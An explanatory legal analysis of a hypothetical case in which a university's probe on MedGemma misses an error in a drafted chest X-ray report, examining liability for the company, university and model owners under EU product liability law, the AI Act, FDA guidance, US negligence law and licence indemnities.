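In a hypothetical case, a university fits a linear probe to activations from MedGemma, Google's gated medical model, to estimate the chance that a draft radiology report contains a serious error. It posts the probe under the MIT licence. A company builds MedGemma and the probe into hospital software that drafts chest X-ray reports and flags any draft with an estimated chance of error above 30%. One draft leaves out a pneumothorax, but the probe puts the chance of error at 12%, so the software doesn't flag it. The radiologist signs the report, the hospital sends the patient home,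 and the lung collapses further.

Suppose the hospital processes 10,000 drafts a year, of which 500 contain a serious error, and the probe flags 400 of those. Without the probe, radiologists would overlook 10% of the errors. With it, they would overlook 2% of the flagged errors but 30% of the unflagged ones, because they have come to trust the software.

| Errors in drafts | Number | Overlooked without the probe | Overlooked with the probe |
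|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 500 | 50 | 38 |

The software prevents 12 overlooked errors a year, but it makes things worse for patients whose errors it misses. The injured patient is one of the 30 in the second row. The chance that a radiologist would have caught the error without the probe is

$$\frac{30 - 10}{30} = 67\%$$

This assumes that the errors the probe misses are no harder for radiologists to spot than the others. If they are harder, the percentage is lower.

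### The patient's claim against the company in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over a network. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies.

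The company manufactures the hospital software and is also liable for defects in the components it integrates, so it cannot avoid the claim by blaming the probe.

To prove that the software is defective, the patient has to show that it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed error does not prove this, but if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The company could answer that nobody expects a probe to catch everything, and that its software reduced overlooked errors from 50 to 38. The patient's case would be stronger with evidence of a specific weakness, for example that the probe misses half of the errors on X-rays from portable machines and the company never tested it on such X-rays. A warning in the manual that the probe misses one error in five would not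 make a defective product safe.

The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Member states may restrict this defence, and it would be difficult to prove if the defect were a common weakness of probes. Kale and Bajwa, for example, have already shown that a probe for pneumothorax had partly learned to detect chest drains.

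The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the probe's score and its test results. If the company does not, the court presumes a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as possible reasons for such difficulty.

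This could decide the outcome in the example. A 67% chance makes the probe a likely cause, even though it might not satisfy a national court that normally demands a high degree of probability. The company would still have the right to rebut the presumption.

The radiologist's oversight does not reduce what the company owes the patient. The patient may also have a negligence claim against the hospital under national law. A hospital that downloads the probe and builds the software itself could be liable as the manufacturer, because the directive covers products that organizations develop for their own use. According to the recitals, these products can include those made for publicly funded services.

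### When the university is exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that posts the probe and its code under the MIT licence and charges nothing should be exempt. The recitals describe almost this situation, in which a manufacturer integrates such software into a commercial product. The patient can then hold the manufacturer liable for defects in the software, but not the original developer.

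The exemption depends on the licence as well as the price. Users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the software, so a probe released only for non-commercial research would not qualify. A probe that PhysioNet shares only with approved researchers would not qualify either, nor would one that carries Google's use restrictions. The university would have to attach those restrictions if the probe were a model derivative.

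In those cases the university could argue that it never placed the probe on the market, because a free release outside a commercial activity does not count, but it would have to prove this. A university that adds restrictions to protect patients or satisfy a model's owner may therefore make its own legal position less certain.

A registration form could cause a similar problem. Under the recitals, software is commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that collects names and email addresses to keep track of who has the probe could argue that it isn't supplying the probe in exchange for that data. The argument would be weaker if the university also used the data to advertise courses.

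The directive describes free software in terms of source code, so it is also unclear how the exemption applies to a file that is almost entirely weights. The AI Act's wording on open models, by contrast, mentions weights (Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal, compares the definitions in several EU laws). The university would be safest if it also published the code for training and running the probe.

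| What the university does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Posts the probe and its code free under the MIT licence | Exempt |
| Posts them free for non-commercial research only | Not exempt as open-source software, but probably not on the market |
| Requires personal details and uses them for marketing | Commercial supply, so the directive applies |
| Develops the probe for the company under a paid contract | Commercial supply, so the directive applies |
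| Publishes only an article about the probe | The article is information, which is not a product |

If the directive applies, the university is the manufacturer of a component, and the patient can claim full damages from either the university or the company. The university is not liable if it proves that the company's design caused the defect, for example because the company ran the probe on a different version of MedGemma.

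A small spin-off company that sold the probe could get some protection by contract. The manufacturer of the hospital software may agree in advance not to recover compensation from a small software supplier, but the patient could still sue the spin-off.

### The patient's claim against the model's owner

Google could be liable if MedGemma itself were a defective component. A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, and Google's health terms are too restrictive for MedGemma to qualify for the open-source exemption.

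However, Google released MedGemma before December 2026. If a model is placed on the market when its developer first releases it, the 1985 directive governs this claim, even though the new directive governs the claim against the company. Google could also argue that an error in a draft does not show that the model is less safe than people are entitled to expect, because doctors and developers know that such models make mistakes. The company, for example, added the probe because it expected errors.

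### What suppliers must agree under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act covers what suppliers must provide to the company responsible for a high-risk AI system (the "provider"), but the Act does not decide who compensates an injured patient. Hospital software is normally high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to certify it. The company cannot avoid this by using open-source parts. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's general exception for open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones.

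The current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the provider and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool or component for the system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the probe, the agreement might cover how the university chose the training reports and which errors the probe tends to miss.

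Suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The MIT-licensed probe is probably exempt. A 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies that require an agreement but not to the list of exempt ones, so someone could argue that a probe is a model and therefore not exempt. The better reading is that a model can also be a component, because otherwise the exemption would not need to exclude general-purpose models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) assumed that models can be components before the amendment was made.

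The exception does not cover MedGemma, because Google's health terms are not an open-source licence. Those terms have no provision for giving technical help to a medical device company, so the company would need a further agreement with Google.

The company has time to negotiate a written agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A patient injured in 2027 could therefore sue under the Product Liability Directive before the company had to comply with Article 25(4).

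### When the software is a medical device in the United States

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on software that helps health professionals make decisions. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and DNA sequences.
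- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a radiologist's written report.
- It supports professionals' decisions without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The company's software does not meet the first criterion, because MedGemma analyses the X-ray. The company might argue that the probe is a separate function that only checks text, but the activations it uses also depend on the image. A probe that used a genomic model to interpret a patient's DNA sequence would have the same problem.

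A version of the product that worked only with text might avoid device regulation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings for the radiologist to review. Software that also analyzes the image remains subject to FDA oversight. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter makes the same distinction.

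But a text-only probe could still fail the last criterion. A radiologist who sees an estimate of 12%, or no flag, cannot tell how the software reached that result. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced its suggestions. A developer could add feature labels as an explanation, but they would need to be much more reliable than most labels in MAIRA-2's dictionary.

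Whether software is a medical device under the FDA's definition depends on what it is for, so a university that posts a probe for research is unlikely to be making one. Its position would be weaker if it advertised the probe as a way for hospitals to check patients' reports.

The FDA has not settled how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, such as models that draft reports. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests judging risk by how strongly the software directs people towards an action and how serious the consequences of an error would be (Covington, 2026). Software that shows a score beside each draft would rank lower on the first scale than software that lets hospitals send out unflagged reports without a radiologist. The paper is not guidance, and the public comment period ended on 19 October.

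In the paper, the FDA also suggests testing the finished device, not the underlying model alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The company would then have to test the probe, the threshold and MedGemma together, and could not rely on the university's published accuracy figures. Google could give the FDA confidential information about the model, but the company would still be responsible for showing that its device was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

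No device like the one in the example seems to be on the US market yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorized AI devices but none that appears to use generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts one, a narrow language model function that works under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Products that draft radiology reports are getting closer to the market. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted one of them breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). This designation offers developers faster interaction with the agency but does not permit them to sell the product.

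### Negligence and product liability in American courts

A patient in the United States would sue mainly under state law. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American courts sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A company should take a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of that harm. Suppose it costs $50,000 to test the probe on a hospital's own X-rays, and there is a 50% chance that this would prevent an injury costing $400,000. The expected benefit is $200,000, so skipping the test looks careless.

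Product liability rules differ between states. Many hold commercial sellers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but in disputes over design and warnings, courts often ask what a reasonable company would have done. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and where it isn't, the patient would have to rely on negligence.

The university is probably safe from strict product liability because it did not sell the probe. A negligence claim is possible but would be difficult to prove, since a court would have to find that the university owed a duty to patients it had never dealt with. The university would be most exposed if it published a detection rate it had never measured or left out a failure it knew about. State universities may also have partial immunity from such claims.

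FDA clearance would not necessarily protect the company from liability. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed injured patients to bring state-law claims over a device cleared this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims over devices that had passed the FDA's stricter premarket approval.

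### What contracts can shift

Google offers MedGemma without a warranty and excludes liability "to you", meaning the people who accept its health terms. The patient has not accepted them, so neither this exclusion nor the choice of California courts binds the patient. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. The disclaimer in the probe's MIT licence likewise would not affect the patient's rights, though it might stop the company from recovering money from the university.

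Google also requires users to indemnify it, which means paying its legal costs and any compensation it owes, if their use of MedGemma results in an injury. This duty clearly covers the company, which ran the model on the patient's X-ray. The university ran the model only to train the probe, and could argue that the injury resulted from the company's later decisions. Google would reply that the probe would not exist without the university's use of MedGemma.

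Users must also indemnify Google if their modifications of the model, including model derivatives, violate someone's privacy rights. If the probe exposed information about patients in its training data, the university might have to pay Google's costs even if the company had never used the probe. If radiologists judged the reports used to train the probe, it is probably not a derivative, and this clause would matter less.

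The indemnity has no upper limit and continues after the agreement ends. The terms define "you" as both the person who accepts them and any organization that person represents. A doctoral student who accepts the terms for a university project may therefore have given the indemnity personally as well. The indemnity does not apply where the law prohibits it, and some public universities cannot lawfully give open-ended indemnities.

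Google also forbids any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. The company selling the device can lower this risk by registering it in its own name and not presenting it as a Google product. If the risk remains, Google can end the agreement. The ban gives Google a claim against the company but does not bind the regulator. It also does not stop a European court from treating Google as the manufacturer of a component under the Product Liability Directive, which has its own definition of "manufacturer".

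The contracts would be different if the university had used MAIRA-2. Before downloading that model, users accept Microsoft's research-only notice, which gives them "sole responsibility for any use", including in a product meant for patients. The product's maker would already be breaching the model's non-commercial licence.

The notice would help Microsoft show that it had warned the company, and would make it harder for the company to claim it had relied on Microsoft. Unlike Google's terms, the notice contains no promise to pay the owner's costs. A patient could also use the notice as evidence that Microsoft foresaw someone putting MAIRA-2 into a clinical product, because European courts consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether a product is defective.

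| Claim | Effect of the contracts |
|---|---|
| Patient against the company | None, because the patient agreed to nothing |
| Patient against Google or Microsoft | None on the patient's rights, though a warning may be evidence of reasonable care |
| Company against the university | The MIT licence's disclaimer probably blocks most claims |
| Google against the company | The indemnity gives Google a strong claim |
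| Google against the university | The indemnity gives Google an arguable claim |
| Microsoft against its users | The notice alone gives Microsoft no right to repayment |

An indemnity is useful only if whoever gave it can pay. Suppose a European court holds both Google and the company liable for €1 million, and the company is insolvent. The patient can collect the full amount from Google. Google's claim against the company would then be worthless, so it would have a strong reason to test its claim against the university.
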